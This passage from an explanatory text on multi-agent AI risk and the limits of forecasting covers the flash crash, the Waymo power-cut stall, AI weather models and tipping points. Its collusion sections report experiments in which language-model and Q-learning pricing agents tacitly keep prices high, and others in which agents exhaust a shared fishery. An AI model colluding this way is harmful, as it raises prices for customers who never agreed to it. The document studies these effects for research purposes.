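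Someone has to watch for side effects, because an agent with no incentive to change people may still change them. Carroll and colleagues' method of predicting such changes before deployment would help, if the people using it can stop the deployment.

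## What can emerge when many AI agents act in one system?

An agent that models its own influence correctly and has no incentive to do harm can still contribute to a bad outcome because of how other agents react. Suppose a shop's pricing agent learns from its records that a 10% price cut brings in a third more customers, but the records come from months when a rival shop kept its prices fixed. If the rival installs an agent too, that agent may match the cut within the hour, and neither shop gains many customers. The first agent could add the rival's agent to its model, but the rival's agent is also learning, partly from what the first agent does, so acting on the model can make it out of date.

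When many AI agents act in one system, they can amplify one another's actions, keep prices high without agreeing to, all need help at the same moment, or use up a resource they share.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, with no news to explain it. Staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the event in a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary. The main selling program was simpler than an AI agent in today's sense. It followed a fixed rule, which makes its part in the crash easier to understand.

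The trouble began with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled the market, and standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, while the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts with methods that also considered price and time.

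High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than 3,000 or 4,000, so they soon began reselling them. This raised the trading volume, which made the mutual fund's program sell faster, although other investors had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold.

This is a reinforcing loop, and some arithmetic shows what its strength depends on. Suppose other business produces V trades a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, including the first sale. The program's sales per minute, S, then follow

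S(t+1) = 0.09·(V + m·S(t))

If nobody resells, m is 1 and S settles at about 10% of V. With m = 5 it settles at 16%, and with m = 10 at 90%. Above m = 11.1, which is 1/0.09, sales grow every minute until the program has nothing left to sell. The mutual fund company could choose the 9%, but m depended on other firms' programs. (The formula leaves out buyers who step in when prices fall, so it illustrates the danger in the rule and doesn't reconstruct the day.)

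The E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. Then, in 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. Offers to buy dropped below 1% of their morning level, and the price fell another 1.7%. At 2:45:28 the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to recover.

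By then a second crisis had begun in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that stopped trading after a sudden price move so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but so many firms withdrew together that some shares had no real buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, ranging from a cent or less to $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's regulator later cancelled them.

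### Who or what caused it?

In 2015 US authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. His orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest fall.

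In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the market's orders millisecond by millisecond. They found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices, and they consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. Their data fit the regulators' original account, though they can't rule out that some programs reacted to distant orders.

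Fortune (2016) reported that this account was widely criticized and that the E-mini's exchange disputed it. Menkveld and Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, present suggestive evidence that the trading that normally keeps prices in line across markets broke down. A large seller in one market would then have had to rely on the buyers in that market alone. Nobody can rerun the day to settle the matter, and Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts don't have the specifications of the programs that were trading.

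*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compares the day of the crash with the three days before it. The relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and prices did not change when prices fell. Together, the short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the mutual fund company was selling 75,000. The market could therefore fail without the high-frequency programs malfunctioning or even behaving unusually, so tests of each program on an ordinary day might have found nothing wrong.

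### High prices without an agreement

Pricing agents can harm customers more quietly, by settling on high prices and staying there. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied this in a simulated market, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later adapted the same market for language models. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. Fish and colleagues' demand formula gives these profits per period:

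| Situation | Price of A | Price of B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive prices | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Prices a monopolist would set | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A undercuts B | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

When both sellers charge 1.47, neither can gain by changing only its own price. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. When both charge 1.92, either could gain 7.5 by undercutting the other for one period. But if both then charge 1.47 for just one period, the undercutter loses 11.4, more than it gained. Two patient sellers can therefore keep prices high without communicating, as long as each expects the other to retaliate.

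Calvano and colleagues found that agents trained by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier, consistently learn to charge more than the competitive price. When one agent cuts its price, the other punishes it for a limited time, and both then gradually return to high prices. The result held when the agents had different costs or demand, when their number changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty. *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, covers agents that cannot observe one another perfectly. In that setting, a drop in demand could also set off a price war.

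Q-learning agents need long and costly training before they do this, so some economists doubted it would happen in practice. Language models need no extra training. Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 agents everyday instructions to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they cooperate, and ran the market for 300 periods. Each agent saw the prices and its own results from the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. One version of the instructions repeated that profit mattered most, and the other mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually means more sales. In 21 runs with each version, prices typically ended above the competitive level. They were much higher with the first version, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge. The result holds with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model.

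Fish and colleagues also tested whether trying to avoid price wars was partly responsible. They rewound the runs to an earlier period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war, and let it choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is probably not the whole explanation, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned price wars.

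Agents can also avoid competing by dividing a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents did this when they sold several goods and chose how much of each to supply.

### Would this happen in real markets?

The agents in these experiments mostly faced near-copies of themselves, whereas real competitors differ from one another. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on the language model DeepSeek-R1 to test which differences matter. They instructed some agents to maximise long-term profit and others to maximise short-term profit.

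| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language-model agent, one Q-learning agent | 2–8% |
| One larger model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

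Most of these results make sense if retaliation sustains high prices. A short-sighted agent gives too little weight to later punishment, and an agent that can't see its rival's past prices can't detect when the rival has undercut it. Customers didn't benefit when the models differed in size, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, show that the way a firm connects an agent to the market can matter as much. They used a harsher market, where products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most conventional learning algorithms eventually price near cost there, though some need millions of periods. Language-model agents that saw the raw price history and set one price every period kept prices high. Other agents received only a summary and, every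 25 periods, chose a set of prices with a probability for each. When these agents competed with each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examined only the model and its instructions would miss part of the cause.

Some evidence comes from real markets, but it doesn't yet show language models raising prices. Keppo and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues, who found that pricing algorithms increased profit margins only where all local competitors used them. This fits the idea that high prices depend on how the algorithms respond to one another. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, though these firms may also differ from others in other ways. On this evidence, high prices are most likely in markets with two or three sellers that use similar agents and can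 see each other's prices. The same technology may do little harm in a market with many varied sellers.

### When every copy needs help at once

Copies of an agent can also cause trouble by responding in the same way to the same event, even if they don't respond to one another. Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless cars, and each has a 1% chance of needing human help in any given minute. If the cars' problems are unrelated, about ten cars need help in a typical minute, and more than 20 need it in fewer than two minutes out of a thousand. If instead an event once every 100 minutes makes all the cars need help together, the average is still ten. But during that event, a team that can help 20 cars a minute faces 1,000 requests.

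Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected up to 130,000 customers at a time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. During one large power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the procedure as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. The paper doesn't give the number of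 requests or the length of the delays.

The stopped cars also blocked each other, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. That is hard to do if the company treats each car as independent. Waymo paused its service and has since begun giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should help in the next power cut, but any other event that confuses one car could still confuse them all.

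Central banks worry about the same problem in finance. In 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that if many firms relied on the same few AI models, they might take similar positions and then all sell at once in a crisis. The flash crash, when buyers withdrew, is a precedent, though those firms used separate programs that only had similar safety rules.

A bias shared by many agents can also distort a market under ordinary conditions. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market where some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. All the models tested strongly favoured the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. If most shoppers used such agents, businesses would have good reason to invest in speed over quality, even though no shopper had asked for that.

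### Sharing a lake

Agents that draw on the same resource can exhaust it even if each understands how it grows back. In 2024 Piatti and colleagues tested this with GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to that limit. The agents can talk to one another between catches.

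The agents can each take 10 tonnes a month, 50 in total, indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake goes from 100 tonnes to 80 and then 40, and in the third month there are too few fish for everyone to take 12. If one agent works this out and takes only 10 while the others still take 12, the lake goes to 84 and then 52, and still runs out in the third month. That agent could save the fish by itself only by taking no more than 2 tonnes a month, because the others take 48. An agent with a correct model can predict the collapse, but it needs some influence over the others to prevent it without giving up most of its own catch.

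Most of the models Piatti and colleagues tested failed to keep a simulated, shared fish stock alive, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. The models did much better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, and communication between the agents was also important. The models date from 2024, so their success rates are weak evidence about current models.

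Agents that limit their catch to save the fish behave much like agents that keep prices high. Both give up an immediate gain because they expect their group to do better in the long run. Everyone who depends on the lake benefits when the fishing agents cooperate, but customers pay more when the pricing agents do. Developers who train agents to cooperate better in general may therefore get both sustainable fishing and higher prices.

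### Are these effects just products of the prompt?

A sceptic could argue, with good reason, that such behaviour results from how researchers word their instructions, or from running too few tests. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, one sentence in the instructions changed prices substantially. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, the prompt determined whether an agent was patient or short-sighted. The beer game experiments showed that results can vary a lot when researchers repeat the same test.

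Agents may also be copying patterns from their training data. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes an experiment by other researchers with a social network made up entirely of AI agents. The network had no recommendation algorithm, yet the agents formed opposing echo chambers, groups that repeat and reinforce a shared view. Such groups may form in any network of this kind, or they may have formed here because language models reproduce the human arguments they were trained on.

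The objection is much weaker for the other cases. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents had no prompt and had not been trained on any text about economics, yet they still learned to keep prices high. The flash crash and the stalled taxis happened outside the laboratory. The prompt's influence is also a practical risk, because a shop owner has to write instructions too and is unlikely to know which harmless-looking sentence will raise prices.

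The experiments are a poor guide to how often these effects will occur. Fish and colleagues' 42 main runs are enough to show that their two sets of instructions lead to different prices, but the runs cover only those two sets in one simulated market. More runs would measure the same two cases more precisely without showing what a typical firm's agent would do.

### Looking for loops before deployment

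*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The taxis that blocked one another show miscoordination, the emptied lake shows conflict over a resource, and the high prices show collusion. The paper also lists seven risk factors, such as network effects, selection pressures and destabilising dynamics, which designers could use as a checklist to spot such problems in advance.

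Darius and colleagues propose drawing the system in a notation called Agentology, which has two kinds of diagram. A structure diagram shows who informs, instructs or coordinates with whom. It uses different symbols for people, programs that always respond in the same way, and programs that don't. A process diagram shows the order of events, with the actions of individual agents at the bottom and their combined effects higher up. A dashed arrow marks any place where a later event changes an earlier step the next time round. In a diagram of the flash crash, one such arrow would run from the market's total trading volume back to the selling program.

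Darius and colleagues suggest that a system is usually stable if the feedback between it and its parts includes both reinforcing and balancing influences, and unstable if it includes only one kind. Two examples from earlier sections show that this rule is unreliable. The tank agent that ordered a fifth of the gap each week had only a balancing loop, but the water level settled. The fishery with a catch of 130 tonnes had both kinds of loop, but the fish died out.

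A search for feedback loops can also miss failures that begin without one. The backlog at Waymo started because one event affected all the cars at once, and the feedback from blocked streets came later. To find that weakness, a designer would have to look for anything all the agents share, such as a supplier, a data source or a team of human helpers.

A drawing in Agentology, like the causal loop diagram of the fishery, doesn't show how strong a loop is. The mutual fund company would have had to simulate the other traders' programs to learn whether its selling would level off or keep growing, and it had no access to those programs' rules.

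## How far ahead can a complex system be foreseen?

Even if the mutual fund company had known the rules of every other trading program before the flash crash, it might not have foreseen the crash, because four limits on prediction remain even with a good model. Small measurement errors can grow until they make the forecast useless. A system can be close to a tipping point without any visible sign. Some outcomes can be found only by running the system. People and programs may also change their behaviour in response to what the forecaster does.

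Better measurement extends how far ahead we can forecast, but for the atmosphere probably only to about two weeks. More data helps predict tipping points that approach slowly. Faster computers help with systems that can only be predicted by simulating them step by step, though no computer can answer some questions about them. Greater intelligence helps least when other agents react, because they can become more intelligent too.

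### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows exponentially. An error of size a becomes a·exp(λt) after t days, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the growth rate. If the user can tolerate an error of size b, the forecast is useful for

T = (1/λ)·ln(b/a)

If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day. Each tenfold increase in the accuracy of the starting measurement then adds 6.6 days to the forecast, so a thousandfold increase adds about 20 days.

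Even this can be too optimistic. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small air movements grow faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to the larger scales. Suppose that halving the initial error adds two days to the forecast, and each further halving adds half as much time as the one before. However often forecasters halve the error, they never gain more than four days. Researchers often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stronger limit, since in ordinary chaos every halving adds the same amount of time.

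Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, measured the limit in a conventional physics-based model. They ran it from five slightly different starting states and took the forecast horizon to be the time the runs needed to diverge by a set amount. They then reduced the initial differences in steps, to a thousandth of the uncertainty in today's measurements. The horizon grew as the formula predicts until the differences reached about a tenth of that uncertainty. Further reductions extended it less and less, and it levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much divergence is taken to make a forecast useless.

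### What AI weather models changed

AI weather models are trained on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather, usually to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours later. They now outperform the best physics-based models on many standard measures, with a tiny fraction of the computing power. But none of the six that Selz and Craig tested reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, such as Pangu-Weather and Aurora, the forecast horizon kept growing at the same rate however small the initial error became, as if weather were predictable indefinitely. In others the horizon levelled off, but because of numerical noise. For two models, the noise vanished when the researchers ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

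Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, reached a similar conclusion about four newer models that forecast probabilities. Errors spread to larger scales as they should, but the rapid early growth of small errors was missing. The evidence for this second finding is weak, because three of the four models started with small-scale errors already about as large as they could get.

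Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that the missing butterfly effect and the good forecasts both arise because the training data leave out small, fast movements. They tested this on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables, which stand for large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on widely spaced records of the slow variables predicted them with about a seventh of the error of a network trained on everything. Its errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate. It had learned the average effect of the fast variables without their rapid error growth.

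The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The version that predicts a day at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that predicts an hour at a time managed only 2.0 days, and small errors grew in it much as they do in a physics-based model. (The hourly version also feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often, so compounding model error may explain part of the drop.)

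An AI model can forecast well and still be a poor guide to how far ahead anyone can forecast. If an agent estimated its own forecast horizon by slightly changing such a model's input and measuring how fast the results diverged, its estimate would be too long.

### Has anyone beaten the two-week limit?

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting state of the AI weather model GraphCast until its forecast matched the weather that followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts still had some skill after 33 days.

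The procedure requires data on the future weather, so nobody can use it to forecast. Vonich and Hakim argue that it shows that some starting states lead to accurate forecasts beyond 30 days, and that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns may be predictable at least that far ahead. But the adjustments might instead compensate for faults in GraphCast. When the researchers gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four. GraphCast's error fell by 62% on the same day.

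Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), supports this doubt. They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, and the forecasts improved by a similar amount. Improving a long-range forecast this way therefore isn't enough to show whether the error came from the starting state or the model. In another test, they kept a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gap between the two models' improvements then narrowed from 64% to 10%, so at least some of the correction probably describes the real atmosphere.

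Even if such starting states exist, finding one in advance would be extremely hard. Small differences between GraphCast forecasts eventually double about once a day, and 30 doublings multiply an error by about a billion. Vonich and Hakim had to use higher numerical precision to extend their adjustments beyond 14 days. The two-week limit still applies to practical forecasting.

### Events stronger than any on record

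Forecasting further ahead is of little use if the forecast misses the most important event. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on heat, cold and wind that broke the records set in 1979–2017. The AI models were mostly better than a leading physics-based model on ordinary days, but worse on the record-breaking events. The further a heat record exceeded the old one, the more the AI models underestimated it.

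Wessel, Spuler and colleagues call this comparison unfair in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026). The AI models compared gave a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If 34 and 40 degrees are equally likely, such a model predicts 37, whereas a single run of a physics-based model shows one outcome or the other.

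Wessel and colleagues instead compared sets of 50 or more forecasts, called ensembles, for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, while 9% to 17% were hotter than every forecast from WeatherNext 2, an AI model from Google. The AI model had a smaller advantage against readings from weather stations, where 62% to 63% of records exceeded every physics-based forecast and 50% to 52% exceeded every AI forecast. The study covers only one year and only temperature. Physics World reports that Zhang and colleagues are now testing such models too.

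*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 predicted the locations of about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025 more accurately than the physics-based ensemble did. But it underestimated the strongest winds.

A model seems better able to predict an event that is unprecedented in one region if something similar has happened elsewhere. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI model trained without the strongest cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms. Yet GraphCast predicted Dubai's record rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms in other regions. Similarly, an agent might anticipate a bank run in a country that has never had one, but a reinforcing loop that has never occurred anywhere is much harder to learn from data.

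### Warnings before a tipping point

Near many tipping points, the balancing loop that keeps a system stable weakens, so the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. In the fishery with a catch of 120 tonnes, the fish population recovers a tenth of any small shortfall each year, so the shortfall halves in about seven years. With a catch of 124.8 tonnes, just below the maximum of 125, the population recovers only a fiftieth of the shortfall each year, and halving it takes 34 years.

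When the stock recovers slowly, its recorded level strays further from normal, and each year's level becomes more like the last. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 review by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, covers such signs. They are appealing because an observer can look for them without a model of the system.

The fishery also shows why these warning signs can fail. As the catch goes from 120 to 124.8, the correlation between one year's deviation and the next rises from 0.90 to 0.98. Even with 50 years of perfect fish counts, an estimate of the 0.90 figure would typically be off by about 0.06, so such a rise could easily be chance. Suppose good and bad years typically change the stock by 5 tonnes. At the higher catch, the stock would typically stray about 25 tonnes from its normal level, and the threshold is only 40 tonnes below that level. The fish could well disappear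 before anyone had enough data to be sure of the warning.

In 2021 Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on a large collection of simulated systems to recognise an approaching tipping point. In their tests it usually did better than the simple statistics. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) reports that such detectors can give earlier warning, but are prone to false alarms on systems unlike those in their training data. Some detectors put the probability of tipping at 100% well before it happens, and it is unclear what that means if conditions could still change.

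Tests of early warning signals on real records have been discouraging. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, cited in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026), tested them on plankton records from lakes around the world. Most indicators did no better than chance, and a machine-learning detector did poorly.

Some earlier successes may also partly reflect how researchers chose their cases. *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* points out that systems that collapse purely by chance often show the signals when studied afterwards. Another critique found the signals before changes that were not catastrophic. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (2026) lists both among several critiques.

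False alarms matter more when tipping is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 monitored lakes will tip, and a detector catches 9 of them but raises an alarm for 10% of the healthy ones. The detector then raises 108 alarms, of which 99 are false.

*Learning from the past* (2024) proposes training detectors on artificial records that imitate a system's own past transitions. The method suits a heart that has gone in and out of a dangerous rhythm many times, but it can't help with a system's first collapse. A large shock can also push a healthy system across a threshold suddenly, with no slowing down beforehand for a detector to find.

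### Outcomes that only running the system reveals

Chaos limits forecasts because nobody knows the starting state exactly. In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore proved that some systems are unpredictable even when the starting state is known perfectly. He showed that a single particle moving under suitable forces can simulate any computer program, reaching a certain region if and only if the program eventually stops. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Whether the particle will ever reach the region is therefore undecidable, meaning that no method can answer the question for every starting state.

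No amount of data, computing power or intelligence can overcome this limit, but it applies only to whether something will *ever* happen, with no deadline, and it rules out only a method that works in every case. An exact simulation can determine whether the particle will arrive within an hour. Moore's proof also assumes perfect precision, which no real lake or market has. A stock-control agent planning for the next quarter will probably never encounter the problem.

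The physicist Stephen Wolfram claims more broadly that many systems, including many in nature, are computationally irreducible, meaning that no shortcut lets a forecaster skip steps. This seems to be true of the R pentomino in the Game of Life. Unlike Moore's result, the claim that irreducibility is common in nature is not a theorem. Irreducibility does not rule out forecasting, because a computer may carry out the steps faster than the real system does. For example, a computer can simulate thirty years of the fishery in a fraction of a second.

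Coarser questions can also have easy answers. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied rows of cells that change by simple rules, much like the Game of Life. They grouped neighbouring cells into larger blocks and looked for a rule that described the blocks alone. This worked even for a system that can imitate any computer program, which *Prediction* (2010) describes as relatively simple and predictable when viewed this way. *Prediction* also gives the example of the air in an office. The path of any one molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but forecasting the temperature doesn't require knowing those paths.

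AI weather models similarly benefit from learning only the large-scale patterns. But it is hard to find a coarse description that keeps the information the user needs. For example, an average price for 6 May 2010 would have hidden that day's flash crash. Simulation also loses its speed advantage when the system consists of other computers. A trading agent can't simulate everything its rivals' programs will do in the next second if those programs are as fast as it is.

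### When the system reacts

Economies, unlike the weather, change in response to forecasts. The Lucas critique, mentioned earlier as a problem for the bus company, is that people change how they respond once the rule changes. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about government policy in 1976, and *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes it as central to how economists model whole economies.

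Suppose unemployment is 5% minus half the difference between actual and expected inflation. For years, people expect 2% inflation, and actual inflation varies randomly between 1% and 3%. An agent studying the records finds that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. It advises the government to hold inflation at 4%, and predicts that unemployment will fall to 4%. Unemployment does fall at first, but it returns to 5% once people come to expect 4% inflation. More data from the earlier years would have made the agent more confident in its wrong prediction.

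To predict the effects of a new policy, economists usually model how people decide. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) applies this approach to AI world models. A model that has learned people's decisions separately from the government's rule can predict the effects of a new rule by substituting it for the old one. A network that has learned only the combined result will be wrong. The paper's proof assumes that people's underlying preferences stay the same when the rule changes. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) describes the search for such unchanging quantities as the aim of a branch of quantitative social science.

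Researchers disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), a review of research on inflation and unemployment, describes one analysis that found the critique only modestly important for models of monetary policy. Another analysis concluded that the usual test can't detect the problem in small samples. Some models that include people's expectations were even less stable than simpler ones that fitted the data better, so adding expectations doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

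The effects of small changes are easier to predict than those of large ones. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites the argument that the public takes a long time to notice a modest change in policy, and past relationships can hold until it does. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) adds that the response depends on whether people see the change as a temporary disturbance or a new rule. A shop's pricing agent can therefore learn from a one-day discount how customers respond to one-day discounts, but not how they would respond to a sale every Friday. Customers who use price-tracking agents will probably notice the pattern sooner.

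Forecasting gets harder when the other agents are forecasting too. In a well-known game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best choice is about 33. If they all work that out, the best choice is 22, and each further round of reasoning lowers it, to 15 and eventually to zero. An agent that reasons all the way to zero loses to one that correctly guesses where the others will stop. Extra reasoning helps only if the agent knows how the other players think, and they may be revising their view of the agent at the same time.

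Sometimes no definite forecast can be right. Suppose a smuggler takes one of two roads each night and an inspector watches one of them. If both hear a forecast that the smuggler will take the north road, the inspector goes there and the smuggler goes south. Earlier examples of performative prediction, such as the hospital whose readmission forecasts kept proving false, had the same structure. A cleverer smuggler or inspector would gain an advantage only until the other caught up.

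### What remains predictable

If the smuggler and the inspector each choose at random with even odds, neither can do better by changing. An outsider can't say where the smuggler will be tonight, but can predict that the two will meet on about half of all nights. Weather forecasts can also predict how often something will happen. For every 100 local heat records that WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied three days ahead, about 97 occurred, compared with about 148 for every 100 implied by the unadjusted physics-based ensemble. Such statistics can help people decide how many hospital beds or power stations to keep ready, as long as the system that produced them doesn't change.

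Forecasters can also map the range of what could happen. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used an AI weather model to search for small changes to the starting conditions that would have sent Hurricane Fiona elsewhere. The real storm moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In one simulated version, it followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and had an even lower central pressure than Sandy. They found similar possibilities for four other hurricanes. The method gives neither a date nor a probability, but it shows emergency planners a plausible storm that isn't in the records.

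Structural weak points can be the easiest to foresee, because they don't depend on a particular trigger. No catch above 125 tonnes a year can last in the fishery, whatever the weather. In the simplified model of the flash crash, the selling program sells faster and faster whenever traders resell its contracts quickly enough, whoever starts the reselling. A team that can help 20 driverless cars a minute can't cope with 1,000 requests, whether a power cut or a software fault causes them. An agent can look for such weaknesses without forecasting what will happen on any particular day, but it will find only those that arise from loops and shared dependencies in its model.

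## Could unforeseen feedback lead to a catastrophe?

Share prices recovered within minutes of the flash crash, and the stalled taxis in San Francisco blocked traffic without doing lasting damage. Some researchers think that feedback involving AI could one day do harm on a far larger scale, perhaps harm that nobody could undo. The argument has four premises:

- Companies and governments are placing AI agents in tightly connected systems.
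- Nobody will foresee all of the agents' joint effects.
- Some of the unforeseen effects could be very large.
- People might respond too late to correct them.

Experience with older technology supports the claims about connection and surprise. It also shows that accidents can spread across a continent, though people have so far been able to repair the damage. The most disputed point is whether correction would come too late.

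### Tight coupling

The standard account of tightly coupled systems comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984). In these systems, each step follows quickly from the last and there is little slack, so a fault can spread before anyone steps in. A power grid is tightly coupled because supply must always match demand, while a university is loosely coupled because a lecture can be postponed if the lecturer is ill.

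AI agents work in both kinds of system. An agent that drafts letters can do little damage before a clerk checks them. The driverless taxis that all needed the same team of helpers were much more tightly coupled. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to tighten the coupling further, because firms that insist on strict human oversight will lose ground to rivals that let AI decide.

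The best objection is that tight coupling is a choice. Engineers can add slack, such as spare stock, spending limits and approval steps, and regulators can require it. But a firm that adds slack pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others. Financial systems are already tightly coupled, and how far other systems become so depends partly on whether anyone makes firms pay for slack.

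### Normal accidents

Perrow's other condition is complex interaction, where parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators assumed it had closed because of a light in the control room, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

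Perrow concluded that a system with both tight coupling and complex interaction will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add parts that can interact.

Engineers can't rule out a catastrophe by testing, because a system's parts can fail in too many combinations. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three. If one in 10,000 of those groups of three is dangerous when all three parts fail together, the system has about 16 dangerous combinations. AI agents increase that number because they also adapt to one another, and even a good model of the system can't predict everything they will do.

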